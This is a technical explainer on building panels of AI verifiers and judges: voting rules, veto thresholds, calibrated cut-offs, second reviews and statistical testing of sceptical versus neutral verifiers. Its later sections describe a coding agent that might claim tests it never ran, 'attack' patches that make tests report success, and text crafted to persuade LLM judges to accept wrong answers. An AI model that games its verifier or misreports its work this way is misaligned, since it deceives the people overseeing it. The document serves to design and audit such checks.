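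Suppose three verifiers err independently, each confirming 30% of false claims and refuting 10% of true ones. Under majority vote, the system confirms 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of false claims and refutes 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of true ones. If it refutes a claim only when all three verifiers do, it confirms 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% of false claims and refutes 0.1³ = 0.1% of true ones.

If the errors are perfectly correlated, the three verifiers always give the same verdict, and every rule leaves the rates at 30% and 10%. Real panels fall in between. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a formula for such cases that assumes some items are harder than others for every judge. If p is a judge's average error rate and ρ is the correlation between judges' errors, the error rate on each item follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ −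 1. The formula predicted the accuracy of majority votes to within two percentage points. The middle column below applies it separately to false and true claims, with ρ = 0.4. Each cell gives the false confirmation rate, then the false refutation rate.

| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto: one refutation rejects | 2.7% / 27.1% | 12.2% / 19.0% | 30% / 10% |
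| Majority | 21.6% / 2.8% | 27.8% / 8.1% | 30% / 10% |
| All three must refute | 65.7% / 0.1% | 50.0% / 2.8% | 30% / 10% |

One of these verifiers has a d' of 1.81. Three reach a d' between 2.5 and 2.7 if their errors are independent, depending on the voting rule, and about 2.0 if their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Adding verifiers therefore improves discrimination more when their errors are less correlated, while the voting rule mainly sets the threshold.

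The choice between a majority rule and a veto depends on how much harm each type of error does. At a base rate of 30%, if verifiers' errors are independent, replacing a majority rule with a veto prevents about 57 false confirmations per 1,000 claims but adds about 170 false refutations. The veto is therefore better if a false confirmation does at least three times as much harm as a false refutation.

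A veto also adds to the verifiers' existing scepticism. The invented sceptic from the first section confirms 30% of false claims and rejects 20% of true ones. Under a veto, three independent verifiers with those error rates would together reject 49% of true claims. Three with the rates of the invented neutral verifier, which confirms 75% of false claims and rejects 4% of true ones, would reject only 12% of true claims but confirm 42% of false ones. A veto therefore rejects fewer true claims when the verifiers are lenient.

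### A minority veto for agreeable judges

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of them invalid. Most judges were very lenient, accepting more than 96% of the valid comments but catching fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, so their false confirmation rate was above 75%.

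A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. A "minority veto", which rejects a comment once four judges call it invalid, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Because invalid comments were rare, these rates imply that about two thirds of the comments the veto rejected were valid.

Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its d' was about 1.1 and the minority veto's was 1.2, so the 14 judges combined by the veto were only slightly better than one strict judge at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

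Lowering the veto to a single vote would not have solved the problem. All 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments. If each judge had independently caught 20% of these comments, all 14 would have missed only about 4%. A single-vote veto could also have rejected up to 42% of the valid comments, since every judge approved only 58% of them.

A rule's accuracy also depends on how it treats missing votes. In 9.7% of cases, a judge's reply contained no usable verdict. The majority rule needed eight "valid" votes, so a missing vote counted against the comment. Jain and colleagues used the votes to estimate the share of each model's comments that were valid. The majority rule's largest error was 14.8 percentage points, and repairing the data reduced it to 4.8 points. Missing votes hardly affected the minority veto, which counts only explicit "invalid" votes, and its largest error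 after the repairs was 2.8 points. The researchers chose the veto's four-vote threshold using labelled comments, so a designer with other judges or another task would need labelled data to choose it again.

Someone who only needs to know how often a producer is right can correct for the judges' leniency directly. Let g be the share of correct outputs, T the share of correct outputs that a judge accepts, and N the share of wrong outputs that it catches. Then

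share of all outputs accepted = gT + (1 − g)(1 − N)

Fitting this equation to all 14 judges, with human labels for five of the models, reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. The result applies to a whole batch, so it does not identify which outputs are wrong.

### Mistakes that a panel shares

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured both errors for a panel of three small models from different developers. The models judged short factual claims from memory. Half of the claims were true, and the researchers had made the rest false by changing a number or a name.

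| False claims made by | Rule | False confirmation rate | False refutation rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a number | Majority | 42.7% | 41.9% | 0.39 |
| Changing a number | Veto | 20.1% | 72.7% | 0.23 |
| Changing a name | Majority | 11.9% | 36.1% | 1.54 |
| Changing a name | Veto | 3.5% | 60.6% | 1.54 |

The d' values, calculated from the published rates, did not improve under the veto. It reduced false confirmations only by rejecting more of everything.

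The judges' misses also overlapped. Among altered numbers that GPT-4o had recognised as wrong, all three judges accepted 15.9%, compared with the 5.1% expected if their errors were independent. For altered names, the figures were 3.1% and 0.17%. The observed rate was about 3 times the expected rate for numbers and 18 times for names, but the correlation between the judges' misses was about 0.4 in both cases. This ratio grows when each judge misses less often, because the expected rate falls faster than the observed rate.

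Larger models did not prevent unanimous acceptance of false claims. Of 190 false scientific claims, the small panel unanimously accepted 10, and a panel whose largest members had 70 and 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. In Shu (2026), *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, seven models judged 3,241 programs without running them. Their majority was right 82.4% of the time, while the best judge alone was right 87.2% of the time. The paper estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

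effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.28, the seven judges were worth about 2.6.

Errors were most common on votes of four to three. On these close votes, the panel's false refutation rate was 33.7%, compared with 7.5% on other votes, and its false confirmation rate was 53.6%, compared with 39.1%. A single changed vote can also reverse only these close verdicts. Shu therefore ran some of a program's tests only when the vote on it was close, and let the result overturn the majority. This raised accuracy to 85.6% and required testing 16.2% of the programs.

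Even so, 370 of the panel's 569 errors came from votes with a wider margin, where no extra tests were run. Running the same tests on every program and ignoring the judges gave 87.6% accuracy. The tests came from the full set that defined correctness, so they could never reject a correct program. A less reliable check would help less.

### Do different strategies escape the trade-off?

In *MAVERICK*, an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Dong, Yao and Dong (2026) claim that a group of verifiers with different strategies can escape the trade-off between the two errors. They say that any single verifier can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Their system has three agents with different evidence sources, thresholds and criteria. It releases an output automatically only if all three agree, and sends ambiguous cases to a person.

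Their theorem assumes conditional independence, meaning that when an output is wrong, one agent accepting it does not make another agent more likely to accept it. So if each of k agents accepts a wrong output with probability p, they all accept it with probability pᵏ. The veto rule's 2.7% comes from the same calculation.

Sending split verdicts to a person changes the trade-off. Suppose the three verifiers from the start of this section release a claim when all confirm it, reject it when all refute it, and otherwise send it to a person. With independent errors, they would release 2.7% of false claims and reject 0.1% of true ones, so both automatic error rates would be far lower than for one verifier. But the person would have to review 63% of the false claims and 27% of the true ones. If 30% of claims are false, that is 378 of every 1,000 claims. A single verifier can also make fewer errors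 of both kinds if it abstains more often.

The trade-off between false confirmations and false refutations holds only while the ability to tell true claims from false ones stays fixed, so one agent that consults all three evidence sources might gain part of the same benefit.

In the main experiment, the agents checked 5,094 references, of which 1,280 were fabricated. They reached a clear verdict on 93.4%, leaving about 336 for people to check, and released none of the fabricated ones. Dong and colleagues call this consistent with their theorem, which predicts a joint error rate of at most 0.0024%. That corresponds to an individual error rate of at most about 2.9%.

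The result is a good sign for the system but does not test independence. Finding no errors in 1,280 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 0.23%, with 95% confidence, and that bound is almost a hundred times the predicted limit. If shared mistakes had raised the rate to 0.1%, the experiment would have had a 28% chance of finding no errors. Smaller trials on legal citations and clinical trial records, totalling 400 items, also found no silent errors, but they had even less power to detect shared mistakes.

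A direct test would count how often two or three agents accept the same fabricated reference and compare this with the product of their individual acceptance rates, as Zhou and Lin did for their panel. The test would need many difficult fabrications, such as a real title with one author changed, because agents that almost never err provide few errors to compare.

### When a technical failure counts as a refutation

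A veto rule can also reject correct work that nobody has examined. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed any proof that an agent claimed was complete, and all three had to approve it. If a reviewer crashed or returned unreadable output, the program recorded its verdict as "not approved".

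Twelve attempts reached the reviewers, and none received unanimous approval. In 10 of them, approval was impossible because the Claude reviewer had produced no readable verdict or the connection to it had failed. These failures looked the same as genuine rejections in the stored records, and the program gave no warning. The cause is unclear, though the researchers suspect the way the program read Claude's replies.

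Together, the two design choices made the system reject almost everything automatically, though each seems cautious, because a crashed review should not let a proof through and unanimity is a strict standard. Much rarer failures would still matter. If each of the three hypothetical verifiers failed independently on 5% of claims, and the system counted every failure as a refutation, the veto rule's false refutation rate would rise from 27.1% to 37.5%.

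The system should store a failed review as a separate outcome, repeat it, and alert a person if it fails again. Meanwhile, it should hold the claim without passing it or recording it as refuted.

The panel helped in three cases, where the Gemini reviewer approved a proof that the GPT reviewer rejected. No other reviewer approved any proof. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have reported a solution to the open problem three times. A rule requiring two approvals would also have blocked these proofs, so they are not evidence for unanimity in particular. No expert has judged the three proofs, so one of them may be correct, though this is unlikely.

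#### Critiques that became facts

The system also kept a library of lemmas, small proven results for later agents to use, and extracted them from reviews as well as proofs. Of the 93 lemmas added, 24 (26%) came from reviews of rejected attempts. One reviewer had shown that a proof's equation gave 4/9 instead of the claimed 5/8. The system stored this correction as a separate result, with no note that it belonged to a failed argument.

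Later agents saw at least one of these lemmas cited in 174 (12%) of the 1,469 answers that the library returned. Most of these 174 answers went to a run that had produced no reviews of its own and received the material from the other two runs.

Some of the lemmas were true but useless, and others may have held only under an assumption that the reviewer had made in order to refute it. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the lemmas harmed later work, which would require repeating the runs without the lemmas. The 69 lemmas from proof attempts had not been approved either.

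The same thing could happen in the shop. A verifier might write "if the lock fails, the customer pays twice" while testing the fix, and a system that saved only the second half would give later agents a false report of a fault. Xu and colleagues suggest either extracting nothing from critiques or labelling each statement with the argument it came from and its purpose in that argument. A refutation that a later review overturns also needs a label, or it may keep influencing other agents.

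### A second review of refuted claims

A strict first check produces many false refutations, and a second review can recover some of them. Suppose a reviewer examines every claim that the veto rule rejects and restores 80% of the true ones and 15% of the false ones. Then

false refutation rate = 27.1% × 0.20 = 5.4%

false confirmation rate = 2.7% + 97.3% × 0.15 = 17.3%

Most false confirmations now come from the second review. The reviewer restores only 15% of the false claims it sees, but the veto rule sends it nearly all of them.

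Limiting the review to split verdicts works better when errors are independent. Almost all true claims that the veto rejects have at least one confirmation, while more than a third of the false claims it rejects have none. The table uses a base rate of 30%.

| Procedure | False confirmation rate | False refutation rate | Reviews per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no review | 21.6% | 2.8% | 0 |
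| Veto, no review | 2.7% | 27.1% | 0 |
| Veto, all refuted claims reviewed | 17.3% | 5.4% | 482 |
| Veto, only split verdicts reviewed | 12.2% | 5.5% | 378 |

At ten minutes each, these 482 reviews take about 80 hours. If a false confirmation is three times as harmful as a false refutation, the majority and the veto without review do equal harm. Reviewing all refuted claims is then worthwhile only if the burden of one review is less than about 4% of the harm of a false refutation. For reviewing only split verdicts, the limit is about 17%. These limits depend heavily on the reviewer's accuracy on false claims. If the reviewer of all refuted claims restored only 5% of the false ones instead of 15%, the limit would rise from about 4% to about 22%.

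Zhou and Lin tested something close to a review of split verdicts. When the same three judges disagreed on a claim, they received a trusted reference for it and judged it again, and the majority verdict was final. This review covered 47% of the claims in the set with altered numbers and 34% in the set with altered names. Compared with the veto rule, it reduced false refutations from 72.7% to 23.8% on the first set and from 60.6% to 15.9% on the second. False confirmations stayed at 20.1% and 3.5%.

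This is close to a best case, because the references directly contradicted the altered claims. The remaining false refutations were true claims that all three judges had rejected, so reviewing only split verdicts would miss them. A system should therefore also review a random sample of unanimous refutations. In Agarwal's search for software defects, a real defect that had been unanimously rejected was kept only because a person intervened.

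References can mislead a reviewer too. Zhou and Lin also tested false claims that contradicted themselves. The judges accepted 1.3% of these by majority when working from memory, but 13.8% when given references for all the claims. The judges could use the references to check whether a claim matched its source, but not necessarily whether it made sense. A second reviewer should therefore answer the original objection directly rather than only look for support for the claim.

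#### Who should review

The reviewer should have evidence or expertise that the first verifiers lacked. In the shop, that could be an engineer who knows the payment system, or an agent that can rerun the failed test and read the payment company's records. Another copy of the model that refuted the claim will probably repeat that model's mistakes. The producer can answer the objection and provide evidence, but should not decide, because it may defend its own error.

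Quick checks can come first. If a refutation rests on a failed test, a program can repeat the test, and if it rests on a missing log entry, an agent can search a second log. A person can then review the cases that still need judgement, starting with those where a false refutation would do the most harm. The reviewer should see the claim, the objection and the producer's reply together, because a reviewer who sees only the objection can be persuaded to abandon a correct view.

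Knowing that every claim under review has already been refuted once can also bias the reviewer. In the example with a base rate of 30%, 39% of the claims the veto rejects are true. Reviewers will restore too few claims if they assume that nearly all refutations are right, and too many if they mostly remember the mistaken ones.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Voting rules use only the verdicts. If the verifiers also give scores, a designer can use labelled examples to choose a cut-off that keeps one kind of error below a stated limit.

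In *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) lower a claim's score when the agents disagree about the facts. They then apply a procedure called Learn-Then-Test, which uses labelled data to choose a cut-off that limits the expected false discovery rate (presumably the share of accepted claims that are false). With a limit of 2%, the method had a recall of 71.7%, compared with 47.4% for simpler methods.

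If recall here means the share of true claims accepted, then given 1,000 claims of which 700 are true, the method would accept about 502 true claims and at most about 10 false ones, while the simpler methods would accept about 332 true claims. The guarantee does not cover the roughly 198 true claims that the method leaves out.

The 2% limit also does not directly cap the false confirmation rate. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 claims are true and recall stays the same. The system could accept 681 true claims and about 14 false ones and still meet the limit, but it would have confirmed about 28% of the 50 false claims. The limit is also an average, so a single batch can exceed it.

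Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, control the opposite error. Their method limits false alarms, which are successful runs that the system rejects, so it limits the false refutation rate. A verifier scores an agent's work after every step, and the method then calculates

M = likelihood of the scores so far in a failed run / likelihood of the same scores in a successful run

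The method estimates this ratio from labelled runs and stops an agent as soon as M passes a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using the highest value of M in each successful labelled run. To stop at most 10% of successful runs, the cut-off must be above the highest values of about 90% of them, with some margin because the sample is limited. With the researchers' settings, this requires at least 49 successful runs. With fewer, the method never stops a run, so it stays within the limit but catches no failures.

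On questions from HotpotQA, the researchers set the limit at 40%. The d' values are calculated from their results.

| Method | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs caught | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores with a simple cut-off | 60% | 84% | 0.74 |
| Verifier's scores with a calibrated cut-off | 12% | 36% | 0.82 |
| Ratio M with a calibrated cut-off | 31% | 78% | 1.27 |

Calibrating the cut-off for the verifier's own scores made the system reject far fewer runs but barely changed its discrimination. Combining the scores from all steps into M improved discrimination. But the system still missed 22% of failed runs, and the guarantee places no limit on that figure. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the roles of successful and failed runs to limit missed failures instead. The method would then set no limit on false alarms.

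A limit on missed failures suits the double-charging fix better, while a limit on false alarms may suit an agent that screens thousands of harmless suggestions.

*Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) describes a guarantee that an answer contains only supported claims. An empty answer satisfies this guarantee, so the paper calls for reporting the share of empty answers alongside the guarantee.

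Calibration also depends on future claims resembling the labelled ones. Zhou and Lin tested a rule to trust a panel's agreement unless labelled claims show that its judges miss the same errors. When the false claims contradicted themselves, the rule classified the panel as safe, and the panel accepted about 1% of them. When claims with altered numbers replaced all the false claims, the panel accepted 42.9% of them but was still classified as safe under the original calibration. Repeating the calibration with the new kind of claim revealed the problem in all ten trials.

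## Testing a sceptical verifier before relying on it

A verifier's error rates change with the producer and with the kind of mistake, so rates measured elsewhere are a poor guide to a particular system. A designer can measure them directly:

1. Collect outputs from the real producer and establish which are correct.
2. Include correct outputs that look unusual and wrong ones that look sound.
3. Run a sceptical and a neutral verifier on all of them, with the same model, evidence and compute.
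4. Report both error rates, the abstentions, d' and c.
5. Recalculate the results for the base rate in use.
6. Repeat the runs to see how much the verdicts vary by chance.

### Choosing the test outputs

The same verifier can judge one model's work much better than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. Its Youden's index (1 minus the sum of the two error rates) was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, which is compatible with guessing. Testing it only on Qwen's answers would not have revealed this. In the online shop, the test should use the coding agent's own past fixes, which engineers have tried out.

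*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for choosing the outputs. In this benchmark, an agent reads a task and writes a program to judge other agents' attempts at it. There are 222 tasks and 4,993 test cases, and the test cases fall into four groups. The examples here apply those groups to the double-charging bug.

| Test case | Example | Which bad verifier it exposes |
|---|---|---|
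| Reference solution (correct) | The fix that the engineers adopted | One that rejects everything |
| Valid variant (correct) | A fix that works by a different method | One that accepts only the reference solution |
| Ordinary error (wrong) | A fix that handles quick clicks but not two browser tabs | One that accepts everything |
| Attack (wrong) | A change that makes the test report success and leaves the payment code alone | One that trusts any sign of success |

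It is easy to make plausible wrong outputs by altering correct ones. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) deleted one added line from a correct software patch and removed the last database change from a customer-service agent's run. The altered version sometimes still works, so someone has to test it before labelling it wrong.

The programs in VerifierBench erred mostly by rejecting correct work. Across 19 models, they rejected between 79% and 96% of wrong cases but accepted only 21% to 70% of correct ones. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker whose list of permitted tools omitted a read-only query that the task allowed. The checker rejected all nine correct cases. The agent had tried the checker on a solution that didn't use that query, but it used up its budget for running tests before even that solution passed.

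In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every case for their task. Such a checker would score 100% on a test set with only wrong outputs.

These acceptance rates do not apply to a sceptical verifier that reads and judges each output. A generated program applies the same mistaken rule every time, whereas a language model may reject one unusual fix and accept the next. The four groups of test cases and the lesson about self-testing still apply. Someone who writes a sceptical prompt tends to test it on the outputs they had in mind while writing, so another person should choose the unusual correct outputs.

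The labels need checking too. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because the official checkers were faulty. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. A designer who takes labels from an automatic test suite should inspect every case where the label and a verifier disagree, and a few where they agree, because both may be wrong.

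### Running the two verifiers

The sceptical and neutral verifiers should differ only in their instructions. They should share a harness (the software that supplies a model's tools and prompts) as well as a model, because the harness can also affect the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's Youden's index fell from 0.53 to 0.26 when the model was moved from the benchmark's common harness to OpenAI's Codex.

Reasoning time can have a large effect too. When GPT-6 Astra's checkers judged which functions an agent had called, more reasoning led them to accept 63 more correct cases, but it also introduced 128 false acceptances and corrected only three. If only the sceptic has extra time to reason, a designer cannot tell whether the instruction or the time caused a difference.

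Both verifiers should also review the same amount of work at a time, and that amount should match how the system will use them. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a model with 70 billion parameters wrongly rejected 19% of correct customer-service work when it reviewed two steps at a time, and 94% when it reviewed eight. The test had only 31 correct cases, so the 19% figure could plausibly be from 9% to 36%, but sampling error cannot explain the rise.

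Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Kim and colleagues gave four models four versions of a prompt for checking citations, and the share of genuine citations that a model wrongly flagged shifted by 10 to 37 percentage points. A difference between one sceptical prompt and one neutral prompt may therefore come from incidental wording rather than scepticism. Testing several versions of each and reporting the range guards against this.

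### Reporting the results

The report should give each verifier's confirmations, refutations, abstentions and unreadable replies separately for correct and wrong outputs. Kim and colleagues' rule-based citation checker had a detection rate of 82.0% when abstentions counted as acceptances and 99.2% when they were left out. The d' and c values should therefore be calculated using the same rule that the system will apply to uncertain outputs.

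The share of failures in the test set will usually differ from the share in use, which a designer needs to estimate by labelling a random sample of current outputs. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a verifier that read the last messages of customer-service conversations. It rejected 83 of 137 failed attempts and 16 of 92 successful ones, so 84% of its rejections were right. About 60% of the attempts had failed, but if 10% had failed and the verifier's error rates had stayed the same, only 28% of its rejections would have been right.

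Repeating a test shows how much of a difference in results is noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times, with its settings fixed to reduce randomness. Its verdict changed between runs on 10 of the prompts, but the same model won overall every time. A verifier's error rates are probably also steadier than its individual verdicts. Where individual verdicts matter, a majority vote over several runs helps, but many runs may be needed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that, on average, a majority vote over 11 trials is needed to match the verdict from 50 trials with 95% probability. The judges in both studies compared pairs of answers, so a verifier that judges one output at a time may be more or less consistent.

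Having the verifier judge the same outputs repeatedly is no substitute for testing it on more outputs. If it judges 60 correct fixes ten times each, the 600 verdicts are not independent, because the ten verdicts on each fix are closely related. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that treating such results as independent makes the uncertainty look far too small.

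### Showing that scepticism adds no false refutations

Suppose a designer claims that the sceptical verifier reduces false confirmations "without adding false refutations". In a test, the neutral verifier refutes 4 of 100 correct outputs and the sceptical one refutes 8 of another 100. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but the test was too small to rule out an increase of up to 9.5 percentage points in the false refutation rate.

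A non-significant difference therefore does not establish the claim. This mistake is common in medicine. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a review of 88 studies about equivalent treatments found that 59 had claimed equivalence after a test failed to find a difference.

The designer claims that the sceptical verifier is non-inferior to the neutral one, meaning that its false refutation rate is higher by no more than a stated margin. The claim holds if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the increase is below that margin, which is equivalent to a one-sided 5% test.

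The margin should depend on how much harm extra false refutations would do. If the shop handles 900 correct outputs a month and each false refutation costs €15 of an engineer's time, each percentage point added to the false refutation rate costs €135 a month. A designer willing to spend at most €270 a month on extra false refutations would choose a margin of 2 points.

A designer who chooses the margin after seeing the data can pick one that the result satisfies. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as its original, and none of them had a numerical margin set in advance.

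#### How many correct outputs the test needs

These calculations assume that each verifier judges a separate group of correct outputs. Each test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion if the assumed rates are correct.

To detect a rise from 4% to 8% with a two-sided 5% test, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.04² ≈ 550

To show that any rise is smaller than 2 points when both verifiers really refute 5% of correct outputs, with a one-sided 5% test, each group needs

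n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.02² ≈ 1,470

The second number is larger mainly because the margin is half the size of the difference in the first calculation, and halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of outputs required. The required number also rises steeply if scepticism does some harm. If the sceptical verifier's true rate were 6%, showing that the rise was below 2 points would take about 6,400 outputs per group.

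A small test can make a verifier look more reliable than it is. If a verifier refutes none of 60 correct outputs, its false refutation rate could still be close to 5%, because a verifier with a rate of 4.9% would have a 5% chance of refuting none of them.

#### Testing both verifiers on the same outputs

A paired design, in which both verifiers judge the same outputs, usually needs far fewer outputs than a design that gives each verifier a separate set. Some correct outputs are hard for any verifier to accept, and pairing prevents one verifier from getting more of them than the other, which would distort the comparison.

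| | Neutral refutes | Neutral does not refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Sceptical refutes** | 18 | 18 |
| **Sceptical does not refute** | 6 | 558 |

The false refutation rates are 4% for the neutral verifier and 6% for the sceptical one. McNemar's test uses only the 24 outputs on which the verifiers differ. If neither verifier were more prone to false refutations, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur 2.3% of the time. With the same rates in two separate groups of 600, the p-value would be 0.11.

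McNemar's test can show that the verifiers differ, but a non-significant result does not show that they are equally good. To show that they are, the designer again needs a margin. In this example, the 90% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 points, so the sceptical verifier fails if the margin is 2 points.

Singh gives a formula for the number of outputs that a paired test needs. If m is the margin and D the share of outputs on which the verifiers differ, then, assuming no true difference between their rates,

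n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × D / m²

| Share on which they differ (D) | Correct outputs needed for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 310 |
| 4% | About 620 |
| 9.5% | About 1,470 |

Two verifiers that each have a false refutation rate of 5% would differ on 9.5% of correct outputs if their mistakes were unrelated. Compared with the earlier calculation, pairing would then save only the labelling of a second group. Verifiers that share a model will normally have more mistakes in common, and so differ on fewer correct outputs.

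A small team that cannot label even 300 correct outputs can choose a wider margin, provided it reports this. With a margin of 5 points and verifiers that differ on 4% of outputs, about 100 correct outputs are enough.

### Comparing the expected costs

A developer who knows the error rates of two verifiers can calculate which one to use. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of the coding agent's outputs are wrong and that testing the verifiers gave the following rates.

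| | Neutral | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs: confirmed / refuted / uncertain | 40% / 50% / 10% | 18% / 67% / 15% |
| Correct outputs: confirmed / refuted / uncertain | 94% / 4% / 2% | 86% / 9% / 5% |

A false confirmation costs €120, a false refutation €15, and an uncertain verdict €8 because an engineer must settle it. The sceptical verifier will run more tests in use than the neutral one, so its checks cost €0.50 each instead of €0.10. Correct verdicts cost nothing further.

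Let p be the base rate, A the false confirmation rate and B the false refutation rate. Let U_w and U_c be the abstention rates on wrong and correct outputs, and k the cost of one check. With C_fc, C_fr and C_a as the costs of a false confirmation, a false refutation and an abstention,

expected cost per output = p(A × C_fc + U_w × C_a) + (1 − p)(B × C_fr + U_c × C_a) + k

| Per 1,000 outputs | Neutral | Sceptical |
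|---|---|---|
| False confirmations | 40 × €120 = €4,800 | 18 × €120 = €2,160 |
| False refutations | 36 × €15 = €540 | 81 × €15 = €1,215 |
| Abstentions | 28 × €8 = €224 | 60 × €8 = €480 |
| Checks | €100 | €500 |
| **Total** | **€5,664** | **€4,355** |

The sceptical verifier saves about €1,300 per 1,000 outputs, even though it refutes more than twice as many correct outputs. Without a verifier, the 100 wrong outputs would cost €12,000.

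At the original error rate, the sceptical verifier remains cheaper than the neutral one as long as a false confirmation costs more than about €61. At the original costs, it remains cheaper as long as more than about 5% of outputs are wrong. If the coding agent improves until only 3% of its outputs are wrong, the neutral verifier costs about €2,300 and the sceptical one about €2,900.

The measured rates are also uncertain. If the test had 100 wrong outputs and 300 correct ones, the sceptical verifier's false confirmation rate could plausibly be as high as 27% and its false refutation rate as high as 13%. The higher false confirmation rate would cut its advantage to about €265, and the higher false refutation rate would cut it to about €800. Labelling more wrong outputs would therefore help settle this decision more than labelling more correct ones.

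A third option worth testing before the designer decides is a neutral verifier that gives probabilities, with its cut-off lowered until it lets through only 18% of wrong outputs. If the system holds back uncertain outputs, d' is 1.81 for the neutral verifier and 2.00 for the sceptical one, so most of the difference between them comes from the threshold. With the lower cut-off, the neutral verifier would hold back about 41 more correct outputs per 1,000 than the sceptical one, which would cost roughly €330 to €620. It would also save €400 on checks, making the two options nearly equal.

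### Watching for failure in use

A verifier's behaviour can change after it has passed its test, even if the prompt stays the same. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same citations in May and September 2026, and the share of genuine citations that it flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. They attribute such changes to drift in the online services they used to access the models.

Two routine checks reveal most problems. The first is to mix outputs known to be correct or incorrect into the verifier's normal work, without marking them. The share of these incorrect outputs that the verifier confirms measures its false confirmation rate, and the share of the correct ones that it refutes measures its false refutation rate. The system must stop the planted errors from taking effect, whatever the verdict. The second check is to have people examine a random sample of refuted work.

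| Sign of failure | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Refutations rise, but the number of real faults found does not | The verifier refutes more readily | Audits of refuted work find more correct outputs, and the verifier refutes more of the seeded correct ones |
| Abstentions grow | The verifier has lost access to evidence, or the work has changed | It also abstains on seeded outputs that it used to settle |
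| Confirmations rise, but users report as many faults as before | The producer writes to please the verifier | It confirms more seeded errors written in the producer's current style |

In the cost example, the sceptical verifier refutes 148 of every 1,000 outputs, and 67 of those (45%) are wrong. Suppose it later refutes 230, and an audit finds that only 29% of these are wrong. That is still about 67 real faults, so the 82 extra refutations were all of correct outputs. If the producer had become careless, the number of real faults found would have risen as well.

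An audit has to include confirmed work to find mistakes that the verifier missed, but this is slow when most confirmations are right. About 2% of the sceptical verifier's confirmations are false in this example, so an audit of 100 confirmations would find around two mistakes. Seeding 100 errors would produce about 18 false confirmations, which makes a change in how often the verifier confirms errors much easier to see. The seeds should include mistakes that users found after release, because invented errors are often easier to catch.

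If a producer, such as the coding agent, revises its work until the verifier accepts it, wording that helps win acceptance will tend to survive, even without any intention to deceive. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers searched for the text most likely to persuade a judge, judges accepted more than 90% of wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. With more realistic additions, the rate was between 27.5% and 58% for judges based on Llama models, and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

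The shop's coding agent might start writing "tested with two rapid clicks" in every report, whether or not it ran that test. The designer can check whether the phrase affects the verdict by giving the verifier the same seeded errors with and without it. If more errors pass with the phrase, the verifier should judge the code and its own test results without seeing the report.

When any of these signs appears, the designer can rerun the original test set and compare the new error rates with the old ones. A list of newly failed cases from a single run is not enough, because in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed between identical runs. The designer should also repeat the whole comparison after replacing the model, rewriting the prompt or changing the tools.
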